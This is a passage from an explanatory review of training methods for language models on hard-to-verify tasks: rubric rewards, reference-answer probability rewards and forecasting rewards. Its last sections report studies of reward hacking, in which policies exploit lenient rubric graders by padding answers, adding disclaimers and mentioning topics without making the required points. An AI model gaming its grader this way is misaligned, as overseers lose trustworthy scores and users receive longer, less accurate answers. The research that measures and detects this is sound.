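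Checklist scoring also took a lot of computation. Scoring every item 25 times took about 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end H100 processors. Scoring each item five times cut this to 40 hours, but the resulting policy followed difficult constraints less reliably.

### Where the criteria come from

Experts are the obvious people to write rubrics, but they are slow and expensive. In Gunjal and colleagues' HealthBench experiment, physicians' rubrics gave 34.8%, about the same as the 35.9% from rubrics that a language model wrote with reference answers. When the model wrote rubrics without reference answers, the result fell to 32.0%. Expert knowledge still seems to help, but experts can provide it by writing a good answer instead of a list of criteria. Many may find an answer easier to write, especially if they can't say what makes it good.

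A language model that writes a checklist from the prompt alone tends to restate the prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues got better checklists by collecting answers from four models of different sizes and then asking a larger model to list the ways an answer could fail. The researchers reviewed 50 instructions by hand and preferred these checklists in 56% of cases and the prompt-only ones in 38%. The policy trained with these checklists also scored higher on FollowBench (75.3 compared with 72.8).

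Even these checklists omitted a requirement that a human reader would take for granted, and in early experiments policies sometimes wrote an overview of the requested text instead of the text itself. The researchers then added a criterion to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

Good criteria also have to distinguish between the policy's answers, because the policy learns nothing from even a correct rubric if every answer gets the same score. For example, if all 16 answers in a group mention warning signs, each gets the same 5 points, which cancel out in the advantages.

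*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) generates rubrics with an algorithm called recursive rubric decomposition. A language model proposes criteria from the prompt and a set of sampled answers, and the algorithm counts how many of the answers meet each criterion. If too many do, the model splits the criterion into narrower ones. For example, "Lists warning signs" might become separate criteria for trouble breathing, a stiff neck and unusual drowsiness. The algorithm then removes criteria that overlap or conflict, and repeats the process until it has removed a set number of criteria.

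In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built about 110,000 rubrics with a similar approach. A language model first writes criteria from the prompt, an example answer and some general principles. The pipeline then merges lists from several models, so that one model's omissions matter less. Finally, a model compares two of the best answers and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, a criterion that code be correct might become one that it handle a rare input efficiently. Rubrics for medicine and writing had more than 30 criteria on average, and even Qwen3-235B, a large open model, earned only about 60% of the available points.

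To test the rubrics separately from the questions, Li and colleagues kept the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and replaced only the rubrics. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained on the original rubrics scored 47.7 on HealthBench, and one trained on the replacements scored 62.1. With the full training pipeline, the 14-billion-parameter model reached 69.3, above the 67.2 reported for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. The lead did not extend to GPQA-Diamond, where the model scored 58.5 and GPT-5 scored 85.7. It may partly reflect the overlap between the model's training and HealthBench, which both use detailed medical rubrics.

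All these methods depend on what the rubric-writing model knows. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a step in which a model gathers evidence about the question before it writes the criteria. This could help with recent or specialised facts, but it could not supply a criterion that no source contains.

Published reports only partly show how much companies use rubrics to train the models they release. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, cite Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, for using rubrics to grade writing. Li and colleagues list Baichuan-M2, a medical model from another Chinese company, among models trained with rubrics. Neither citation shows how much of the reward came from rubrics or how much they improved the finished product. Researchers at Meta, Apple and the carmaker Li Auto have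 published the rubric experiments in this section, but their papers don't establish that these companies train their products the same way.

### Research plans

A research plan is hard to verify because the direct test is to carry it out. Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, instead drew rubrics from published papers. A language model extracted a research goal, the features a good plan would need, and a reference solution from each paper. A second language model reduced the features to ten criteria. The machine-learning part of the dataset had 6,872 training goals.

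The grader was a frozen copy of the policy, Qwen3-30B, from before training. Its grades could still improve the policy because it had access to the rubric and a reference solution, which the policy did not. For each criterion, the grader looked at the relevant part of the plan and listed any violations of seven general guidelines, such as vagueness or needless cost. The plan met the criterion only if there were no violations. The reward was the share of criteria met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words because early policies had learned to write increasingly long plans.

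Experiments on a smaller policy, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the judge, suggest that the criteria from the papers and the general guidelines both improved training. The full method raised the share of criteria satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached 20.9% without the criteria from the papers and 19.8% without the general guidelines. Training the policy to imitate the model solutions lowered the share to 3.4%. The policy picked up their style but started to ignore requirements in the goal.

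In the main evaluation, 25 machine-learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, one written by the model before training and one after for each goal. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes per comparison. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 before training. When all three experts agreed, they preferred the trained model's plan 31 times and the original model's plan twice.

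In their more detailed answers, the experts preferred the trained model's plans 77% of the time for meeting the stated requirements and 73% for soundness, but only 44% for clarity and 36% for feasibility, two qualities the reward left out. The plans had become more thorough but also more complicated. Goel and colleagues think the grader was bad at judging cost and effort. The criteria may also have contributed, because experts rated only 84% of them as necessary for a good plan. A typical list of ten therefore includes one or two unnecessary criteria, and a policy earns points by adding material to meet them.

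It is less clear how far the result applies to research itself, because nobody carried out the plans and the experts were predicting which would work. The rubrics also come from what one group of researchers did, so a good plan with a different approach could lose points. For the medical goals, only a panel of leading language models graded the plans. On the machine-learning plans, that panel's agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Averages over many plans can still be informative at that level, but a verdict on a single plan is not very reliable.

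### Code patches

Rubrics can also supplement a program's checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that uses rubrics to penalise bad reasoning in mathematics solutions that happen to reach the right answer. It also reports an experiment in which combining verifiable rewards with rubrics worked better than using either alone.

Software is useful for evaluating rubrics because researchers can compare rubric scores with test results. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore a software project and write criteria for judging fixes to a particular bug. The criteria covered whether a patch changed the right files, met the requirements, avoided cheating such as weakening the tests, and would probably run correctly. GPT-5 then scored patches against the criteria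 without running any code.

On 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs, the rubric scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.886 against the human-written tests, meaning a randomly chosen patch that passed the tests would outscore a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time. The researchers then used the scores to pick one of 16 patches from the model Qwen3-32B. Random picks solved 22.6% of the problems, and a perfect choice would have solved 51.4%. Picking by rubric solved 40.6%, compared with 37.1% for an overall score from GPT-5 and 33.6% for tests that Claude wrote. When Claude wrote the rubric without access to the project's files, its criteria were vaguer and the result fell by 4 points.

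When the rubric and the tests disagree, the rubric may sometimes be right. The researchers had GPT-5 review patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It judged that 54% of the low scores reflected real problems, such as a patch that hid a symptom without fixing its cause. The other 46% included cases where the rubric required one particular fix when another would do. GPT-5 had also done the original scoring, so a human review could give a different split.

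Raghavendra and colleagues used rubrics only to choose between finished patches, so the policy couldn't adapt to the grader. Other projects use similar criteria in training. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) adds criteria for how an agent works, including staying within a step budget and not repeating useless checks. *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that a rubric-based reward came close to a verifiable one on mathematics problems while using far fewer known answers. On SWE-bench, the rubric-based reward raised the rate of completed patches by 17.5%, but a patch counted as completed if it wasn't empty and ran without an error, whether or not it fixed the bug.

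## Can reference texts or later events replace a grader?

Reward models and rubrics both depend on a model's judgement of each answer. Two other methods need much less judgement. The first rewards the policy for reasoning that makes a good, already written answer more probable. The second asks the policy to predict an event and scores the prediction once the event has happened.

### Rewarding reasoning with a reference answer

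Many language models write a *chain of thought*, or intermediate reasoning, before their final answer. A good chain makes the right answer more likely. For example, once a model has worked out that 34 − c = 1, it will almost certainly write 33 as the value of c. Training software can measure this effect without a grader by placing the reference answer after the chain and multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the answer's tokens.

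Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, turned this idea into a training method called JEPO. Let $x$ be the prompt, $z$ a chain of thought and $y$ the reference answer. The policy's overall probability of producing the reference is an average over all the chains it might write:

$$p(y|x) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[p(y|x,z)\right]$$

Training should raise the logarithm of this average, but nobody can list every chain, and a few samples give a biased estimate of the logarithm. JEPO instead raises the average of the logarithms, which can never be larger:

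$$\log p(y|x) \geq \mathbb{E}_z\left[\log p(y|x,z)\right]$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm curve bends downwards and so never rises above any of its tangents. Write $m$ for the average probability $p(y|x)$. The tangent at $m$ gives, for every chain,

$$\log p(y|x,z) \leq \log m + \frac{p(y|x,z) - m}{m}$$

Averaging both sides over the chains makes the last term zero, which leaves the bound.

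Suppose the policy writes two chains equally often, and the reference has a probability of 0.5 after one and 0.02 after the other. The average probability is 0.26, and its natural logarithm is −1.35. The logarithms of the two probabilities are −0.69 and −3.91, which average −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1. The bound therefore corresponds to a 10% chance of producing the reference, while the real chance is 26%. The gap would disappear if the reference had the same probability after both chains.

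Raising the bound gives each chain a reward of $\log p(y|x,z)$, so the first chain's reward is 3.22 higher than the second's. It also trains the policy by imitation to write the reference after each chain. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the policy's own final answer affects neither the reward nor the imitation training.

Averaging the probabilities of several chains before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. In this example, drawing two chains at random raises the bound's expected value from −2.30 to −1.82. Tang and colleagues usually drew four chains.

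### Does it work as well as a grader?

Tang and colleagues at Meta first tried JEPO on MATH, a set of short-answer mathematics problems. They compared it with a baseline of reinforcement learning that used Sympy, a program that can recognise equivalent expressions. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, the four-chain version of JEPO did about as well as the baseline on test problems. With a 70-billion-parameter model, it reached about 70% accuracy, slightly ahead of the baseline.

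The second dataset, Numina, had about 22,000 training problems, and Sympy could not check the answers to at least 40% of them. JEPO could learn from all the problems. Its Sympy score improved more slowly than the baseline's, but it scored slightly higher than the baseline when a language model re-examined the answers that Sympy had rejected. A method that used Sympy's reward when at least one attempt at a problem earned it, and JEPO otherwise, also did well.

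The third dataset contained proofs, which have no short final answer to compare. JEPO made the reference proofs more probable than plain imitation did. Tang and colleagues did not grade any proofs written by the trained models, because even leading models were poor at judging them. The result therefore shows only that the policy predicts reference proofs better, not that it writes valid ones. The two measures did not improve together on Numina, where the Sympy baseline became more accurate without making the exact reference answers more probable.

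*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the probability of the reference answer as the reward, instead of its logarithm. If only one string counts as correct, this method, VeriFree, has the same expected reward as an exact-match grader, but the reward varies less. For a chain that leads to the right answer half the time, VeriFree always gives 0.5, while the grader gives 1 or 0 depending on which answer the policy samples.

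VeriFree also weights the imitation step by this probability. In the two-chain example the weights are 0.5 and 0.02, whereas the basic version of JEPO gives both chains a weight of 1. Zhou and colleagues object that equal weights reinforce bad reasoning. If a chain concludes that there are 7 apples and the reference is 6, JEPO still trains the policy to write 6 after it. The objection is weaker against the several-chain version of JEPO, where the weights are about 0.96 and 0.04.

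The VeriFree paper tests its method by training Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects. The baseline used a separate 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether each answer matched the reference. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Policy and reward | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, grader model | 47.0 | 24.5 | 36.4 |
| 1.7B, VeriFree | 46.9 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
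| 4B, grader model | 63.0 | 34.3 | 44.4 |
| 4B, VeriFree | 63.5 | 35.1 | 42.4 |
| 8B, grader model | 65.9 | 37.1 | 43.9 |
| 8B, VeriFree | 67.2 | 38.0 | 44.4 |

Both methods improved greatly on the untrained models (the 4B model started at 47.2 on MMLU-Pro), and most of the differences between them are small. GPQA-Diamond is a small test, and changing the sampling settings moved the 8B VeriFree model's score on it between 43.9 and 48.5. VeriFree seems to have tied with a small grader, which is still useful because VeriFree needs no second model in memory. But the reference answers had fewer than seven tokens and these three benchmarks are multiple choice, so the tasks were very different from essay writing.

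Zhou and colleagues also tried JEPO on the same questions. The policy's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and the policy ended up performing worse than the untrained model. Noisy data may have been part of the cause. With a cleaner mathematics dataset, JEPO scored 83.0 on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 83.8 for a rule-based grader and 84.6 for VeriFree.

### Limits of a reference

Both methods need a good reference, so neither can be used on a coding task that comes with tests but no solution. An ordinary grader could score answers to that task by running the tests.

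Probability rewards also undervalue correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. If the reference is "8/5", a chain of reasoning that leads the policy to write "1.6" earns little reward. Adding equivalent answers to a mathematics dataset helped VeriFree only slightly, which suggests that the problem is minor for short answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on graders, describes a related method called RLPR, which rewards the average probability of the reference's tokens. Its reward had an ROC-AUC of about 0.90 against human labels on general questions, compared with 0.69 for a grader model and 0.61 for a rule-based check, but it still gives correct paraphrases too little credit.

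The problem is worse for long texts. Suppose a reference essay has 500 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole essay is about $10^{-23}$, so VeriFree's reward is practically zero. The logarithm, about −53, is easier to work with, and a chain that raises each token's probability to 0.91 increases it by more than 5. But a chain can achieve that increase by predicting the essay's argument, the order of its paragraphs or its author's favourite phrases. A chain that plans an equally good essay with a different structure would score lower. Because the reward doesn't separate substance from style, the policy learns to match both.

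Imitation has the same weakness. Goel and colleagues found that their policy copied the style of model research plans and began to ignore requirements. JEPO relies on imitation most where references are long. When Tang and colleagues removed its imitation step for proofs, progress levelled off early.

### Letting events settle the question

Forecasting does not need a written reference answer. If the policy gives an event a probability $\hat{p}$, and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, a common reward is the negative *Brier score*, $-(\hat{p}-y)^2$. This reward favours honest forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.30 for a forecast of 1.

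A model whose training text ends in 2024 can practise on questions settled in 2025, so developers don't have to wait for the events. They must, however, keep the answers out of anything the model reads. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the betting site Polymarket, and later added 100,000 machine-written ones. Each prompt included news headlines published before a randomly chosen forecast date.

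All the test forecasts were dated after the last training question was settled, and OpenAI's o3 model removed test questions whose headlines gave away later information. The researchers also kept only test questions whose scheduled closing date had passed. A question such as "Will X happen before June?" can resolve early only if X happens, so including early resolutions from questions that were still open would have produced too many yes answers. During training, the policy saw each question once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it the outcomes.

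On 1,265 test questions, a combination of seven forecasts from the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190, where lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.215 and OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202. Polymarket's prices scored much better than all three, at 0.151.

Without safeguards, standard GRPO produced a policy that put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1. Removing the division by the standard deviation cut this to 7.9%. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and the policy makes two forecasts, 0 and 0.1. The forecast of 0 scores 0.01 better when the event doesn't happen and 0.19 worse when it does, so 0.1 is the better forecast on average. But dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences count equally, so nine updates out of ten favour the forecast of 0 and the policy drifts towards certainty.

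Outcome rewards also did not score the quality of the writing. Without the division, some answers switched between English and Chinese or became gibberish, so the researchers added a separate scorer to penalise this.

### Questions made from the news

Random guesses on yes-or-no questions are rewarded half the time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) instead uses language models to turn news articles into short-answer questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. The policy gives a name and a probability. A small language model still has to check whether the name matches the correct answer, but this is much easier than judging an essay, and manual checks found the checker at least 95% accurate.

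The reward is a version of the Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for a correct answer. Without the bonus, a correct guess at 10% confidence scores 0.19, and the policy answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions. With the bonus, the same guess scores 1.19, and "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%.

To limit leaks, they used a fixed archive of news instead of a search engine, whose results can include articles updated after the event. They supplied only articles from at least a month before the question's resolution date. Over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, so they also had to clean the questions. Training on the uncleaned questions made the policy worse at forecasting.

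On 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from different news outlets, the finished 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI. Some larger models were more accurate on these questions. GPT-OSS-120B was clearly better on 449 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus.

A policy can also learn to gather its own evidence. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) lets the policy search the web during training, with filters to block later information. The trained policy scored 0.254 on 265 questions, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256 (lower is better). Both scores are slightly worse than the 0.25 you would get by answering 50% to every yes-or-no question.

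### Which questions survive the filter

Events provide a clear reward only if people agree on what happened. Even in December, observers could disagree on the answer to "Will relations between these two countries improve this year?" A question writer can replace it with "Will the two governments sign a trade agreement by 31 December?", which can be graded from official records. The new question is easier to grade but further from what the user wanted to know, because a trade agreement is only one sign of better relations.

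Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, automated this process to build a test for forecasters. Language-model agents drafted 14,073 questions with precise resolution rules, and other agents rated them. Only questions with the top rating for quality, clarity and ease of finding the answer automatically passed, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. An expert checked 100 of these and found three that should have received no verdict, which suggests a rate of about 4%, compared with about 8% historically at Metaculus. The automatic resolver made four errors on the same 100.

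Training sets go through similar filters. Chandak and colleagues started with 744,963 candidate questions and rejected 60% at the first check, most often because the source article didn't clearly settle the answer. They kept one question per article and dropped numerical answers, among other cuts, which left 52,183. About 45% of the answers were people's names and 20% were places. The researchers left out long written forecasts because it was unclear how to grade them.

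Discarding questions skews the mix of topics that remain. Over a third of the questions from Bosse and colleagues concern regulation, government or public policy, where institutions announce their decisions, and they acknowledge that news sources favour current affairs over science. A model trained on such questions gets far more practice at predicting whether a minister will resign than whether the minister's reform will work.

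Short deadlines narrow the range further. The median training question in the *AlphaBet* (2026) dataset looked only eight days ahead. Chandak and colleagues tested longer forecasts by checking whether their model's predictions for events up to 2028 were consistent with one another. Their detailed results show 15% fewer consistency violations on one measure and 4% fewer on another (the main text gives larger gains), but the model became less consistent when predicting both an event and its opposite.

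### Which hard tasks each method reaches

Reference answers are most useful when checking answers takes a lot of work but experts have already written down the correct one, such as a short phrase that answers a chemistry question. They may also convey criteria that experts can't state, but the policy then learns the author's habits too. When tastes differ, a reference represents only one of them. No trusted reference exists for research beyond anyone's competence.

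Forecasting can be used for tasks whose outcomes are delayed but clear, if they arrive within weeks or months or are already on record. It does not help with taste, and it would be far too slow for a choice between scientific theories that takes generations to settle. It also rewards predictions rather than plans. A policy can learn from past trials to predict whether a diet will lower blood pressure, but if it invents a new diet, it has no outcome to learn from until somebody runs the trial.

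## What do rubric graders get wrong, and what do models learn from it?

Most hard-to-verify tasks have neither a reference answer nor an outcome that arrives in time for training, so developers rely on a grader's judgement. A language model grading with a rubric may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or it may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric leaves out something that matters to the reader. Either fault lets a policy raise its score without writing better answers.

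Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two faults separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They worked at Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*.

### A weak grader and a strong one

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from Li and colleagues' RubricHub. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak grader and one with a strong grader, keeping everything else the same. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used to train and test their policies. The strong grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which costs much more to run.

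A reference panel of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but the reward did not use their verdicts. The table compares each training grader's verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy, as a percentage of all verdicts.

| Grader and subject | Agrees with panel | Gives credit, panel doesn't | Refuses credit, panel gives it |
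|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

Undeserved credit is the more dangerous error in training, because the policy can learn to repeat whatever earned it, whereas withholding deserved credit means the policy misses some reinforcement. Language models seem to lean towards giving undeserved credit elsewhere too. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, two human graders agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, while a model agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64, and its most common mistake was to credit what the humans rejected. The paper calls this the better direction of error for a benchmark that ranks models, which is reasonable if the scores aren't used for training.

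To follow the problem through training, Mahmoud and colleagues defined an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps they listed the criteria that the training grader now credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that the whole panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

The sum covers every criterion $k$ for 300 test prompts, where $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members say the answer doesn't meet the criterion. If a policy gains ten equally weighted credits and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as rejected if even one panel member dissents.

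With GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously judged that about two thirds of what the policy was newly getting credit for was not in its answers. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies did not avoid the problem, as versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

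Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a strong grader reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But the steady exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may be little more than ordinary grading error. Before training, the panel judged that the medical answers satisfied about 29% of the rubric weight. At the error rates in the table, GPT-OSS-120B would have credited about 31%. The undeserved 4.8% would be roughly 16% of that credit, which is close to the rate throughout training. The same rough calculation for GPT-4o-mini gives just under a third, but its rate ended at twice that, so the policy must have moved towards answers that this grader misjudged.

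Part of the rise may also occur because the exploitation rate is a share, which goes up when a policy runs out of real improvements, even if the number of undeserved credits stays constant.

Training with the weak grader still improved the medical policy at first. The panel's rubric score for the policy rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by the middle of training, then slipped to 0.36 while GPT-4o-mini's score kept climbing. The policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, followed the same pattern. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain (25% according to the paper's text, but 19% when calculated from its scores). With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and then held steady. A developer with only GPT-4o-mini would have done best to stop training less than halfway through, but could not have known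 this from GPT-4o-mini's scores.

### How far the panel can be trusted

All these figures depend on the panel being more reliable than the graders it checks. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each model with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts per subject. They used macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies "met" cases and how well it identifies "not met" cases, so a grader can't score well by always giving the more common verdict.

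The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. When compared with the experts' rejections, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science. These scores are good for the field. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports, reports scores of 72 to 76 for its automated graders and cites 70.9 for HealthBench's, although the three projects used different answers and rubrics.

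But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1, slightly above GPT-5.4 and slightly below the other two panel members. The experts' labels are therefore no reason to trust GPT-5.4 over GPT-OSS-120B when the two graders disagree. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the labels support calling it the weak grader, though the gap is smaller than its disagreement with the panel suggests.

The experts also graded answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not been trained against these graders. The comparison shows that the panel can apply a rubric to ordinary answers about as well as its best competitors. It doesn't show whether the panel can do the same for answers from a policy trained to score well with another language model, because no human experts checked those.

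### How graders misread criteria

For each of 53,447 undeserved credits, GPT-5.4 read the training grader's explanation and the panel's objections, then wrote one sentence on why the grader was wrong. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three kinds of failure. The table illustrates these failures with invented criteria for the parent whose three-year-old has a fever.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | What the answer contains |
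|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Explains that the dose depends on weight and says how long to wait between doses | Only that the dose depends on weight |
| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that trouble breathing needs emergency care | "Keep an eye on her breathing" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Warns that aspirin carries a risk of Reye's syndrome in children | Aspirin can upset a child's stomach |

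In each case the answer mentions the right subject without making the required point. A human reading quickly might be equally generous. But this generosity gives a policy the same reward for a passing mention as for a full explanation, and a passing mention is easier to write.

Clearer instructions might not stop graders from making these mistakes. Their prompt already included an instruction to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing, except for examples introduced by phrases such as "including". Yet the most common mistake was still giving credit when a required part was missing.

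GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses come from rubric grading in general, not from one model. They may be right, but GPT-5.4 wrote all the diagnoses, and a single model would tend to describe different mistakes in similar terms.

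### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure, the *self-internalisation gap*, which needs no grader. It compares how the policy writes with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and collect ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the probability that the same policy assigns to each answer with the rubric in view and without it. If $\ell_{\text{with}}$ and $\ell_{\text{without}}$ are the average log-probabilities per token, the gap is

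$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right]$$

The average is normally below zero, because the answers are sampled from the policy when it is given the rubric. At a gap of −0.4, removing the rubric multiplies the probability of a typical token by $e^{-0.4}$, or about 0.67. At a gap of zero, the policy would write the same way with or without the rubric.

This works as a standard because the policy can already meet most criteria when it is shown them. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when the policy was shown the rubric and 0.25 when it wasn't, and training never closed that gap. Rubric training therefore seems to teach a model of this size more about which points to include than about how to make them.

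Under the weak grader, the gap stopped closing partway through training and then levelled off or widened, while under the strong grader it kept closing. In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate well whatever the reason, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. For the medical policies with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score. For the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked at step 325 and the panel's score at step 400.

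Stopping at the gap's peak had a modest practical benefit. It would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% below when stopping at the peak of GPT-4o-mini's score. Stopping late did limited damage by this measure because the panel's score fell so little after its peak. The gap also uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't be used to detect when the rubric itself is incomplete.

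### An accurate grader with an incomplete rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues then looked for damage that the rubric would not reveal. They compared answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader with those of the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel of three models used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. Neither method produced a tie on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the panel preferred the trained policy with the rubric and the original without it.

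The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average change in these ratings from the original model to the trained one, on the study's own medical prompts and on HealthBench.

| Quality | Own prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −0.27 |
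| Safety | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −0.24 |

With a stronger grader than GPT-4o-mini, the overall rating fell less than half as far in medicine and about a fifth as far in science.

However, the researchers told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors when judging without a rubric, and to rate a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also defined factual correctness by the number of false claims, so an answer three times as long would lose marks even if each claim were just as reliable. These instructions were not neutral, and different ones might have produced a smaller reversal. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where the judges preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, excluding ties.

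The policy trained with the strong grader improved from 0.21 to 0.32 on HealthBench's rubrics, but judges without those rubrics rated its answers to the same kind of prompt as slightly worse than before. A higher score on a rubric-based benchmark is therefore weak evidence that rubric training has made a policy better overall.

No doctors compared these answers, and people might not share the judges' preference. In Goel and colleagues' study of research plans, human experts preferred the trained policy's plans overall but marked them down for feasibility, which its reward had left out.

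### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues think the fault lies in what rubrics usually reward. They used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, and 8.6% was for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented detail. HealthBench, which has criteria with negative points, was more balanced, with 76.1% for including and 22.5% for avoiding.

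The imbalance is hard to avoid when writing a rubric. A doctor can list the six things a good answer about fever should mention, but not all the ways an answer might be misleading, padded or beside the point.

The trained policy improved on the criteria that carried more weight, which were those for including something. It satisfied 42.5% of these, up from 27.6%, while its rate on the criteria for avoiding something fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add a disclaimer like that to almost any medical answer. Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

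Following each prompt through training shows that these changes were related. When an answer met more of the criteria for including something, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of these criteria met, so the policy seems to have made more mistakes simply because it made more claims.

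Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not retrain with added negative criteria or different weights, which would have tested the explanation directly. They also trained only one policy per setting, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

A later study, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), came closer to a test and found a similar reversal with a different policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on RubricHub's medical prompts. The model's score on HealthBench's ordinary criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set that physicians had written to assess whether an answer makes the right decision for the user. A language model graded the answers on both sets.

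Cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria combine helped more. When the researchers kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, the policy recovered about a third of the loss. Their explanation is that a sum lets a policy make up for a missed decision with easy points. They tested this incentive by editing answers from the untrained model. Naming one more relevant item, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

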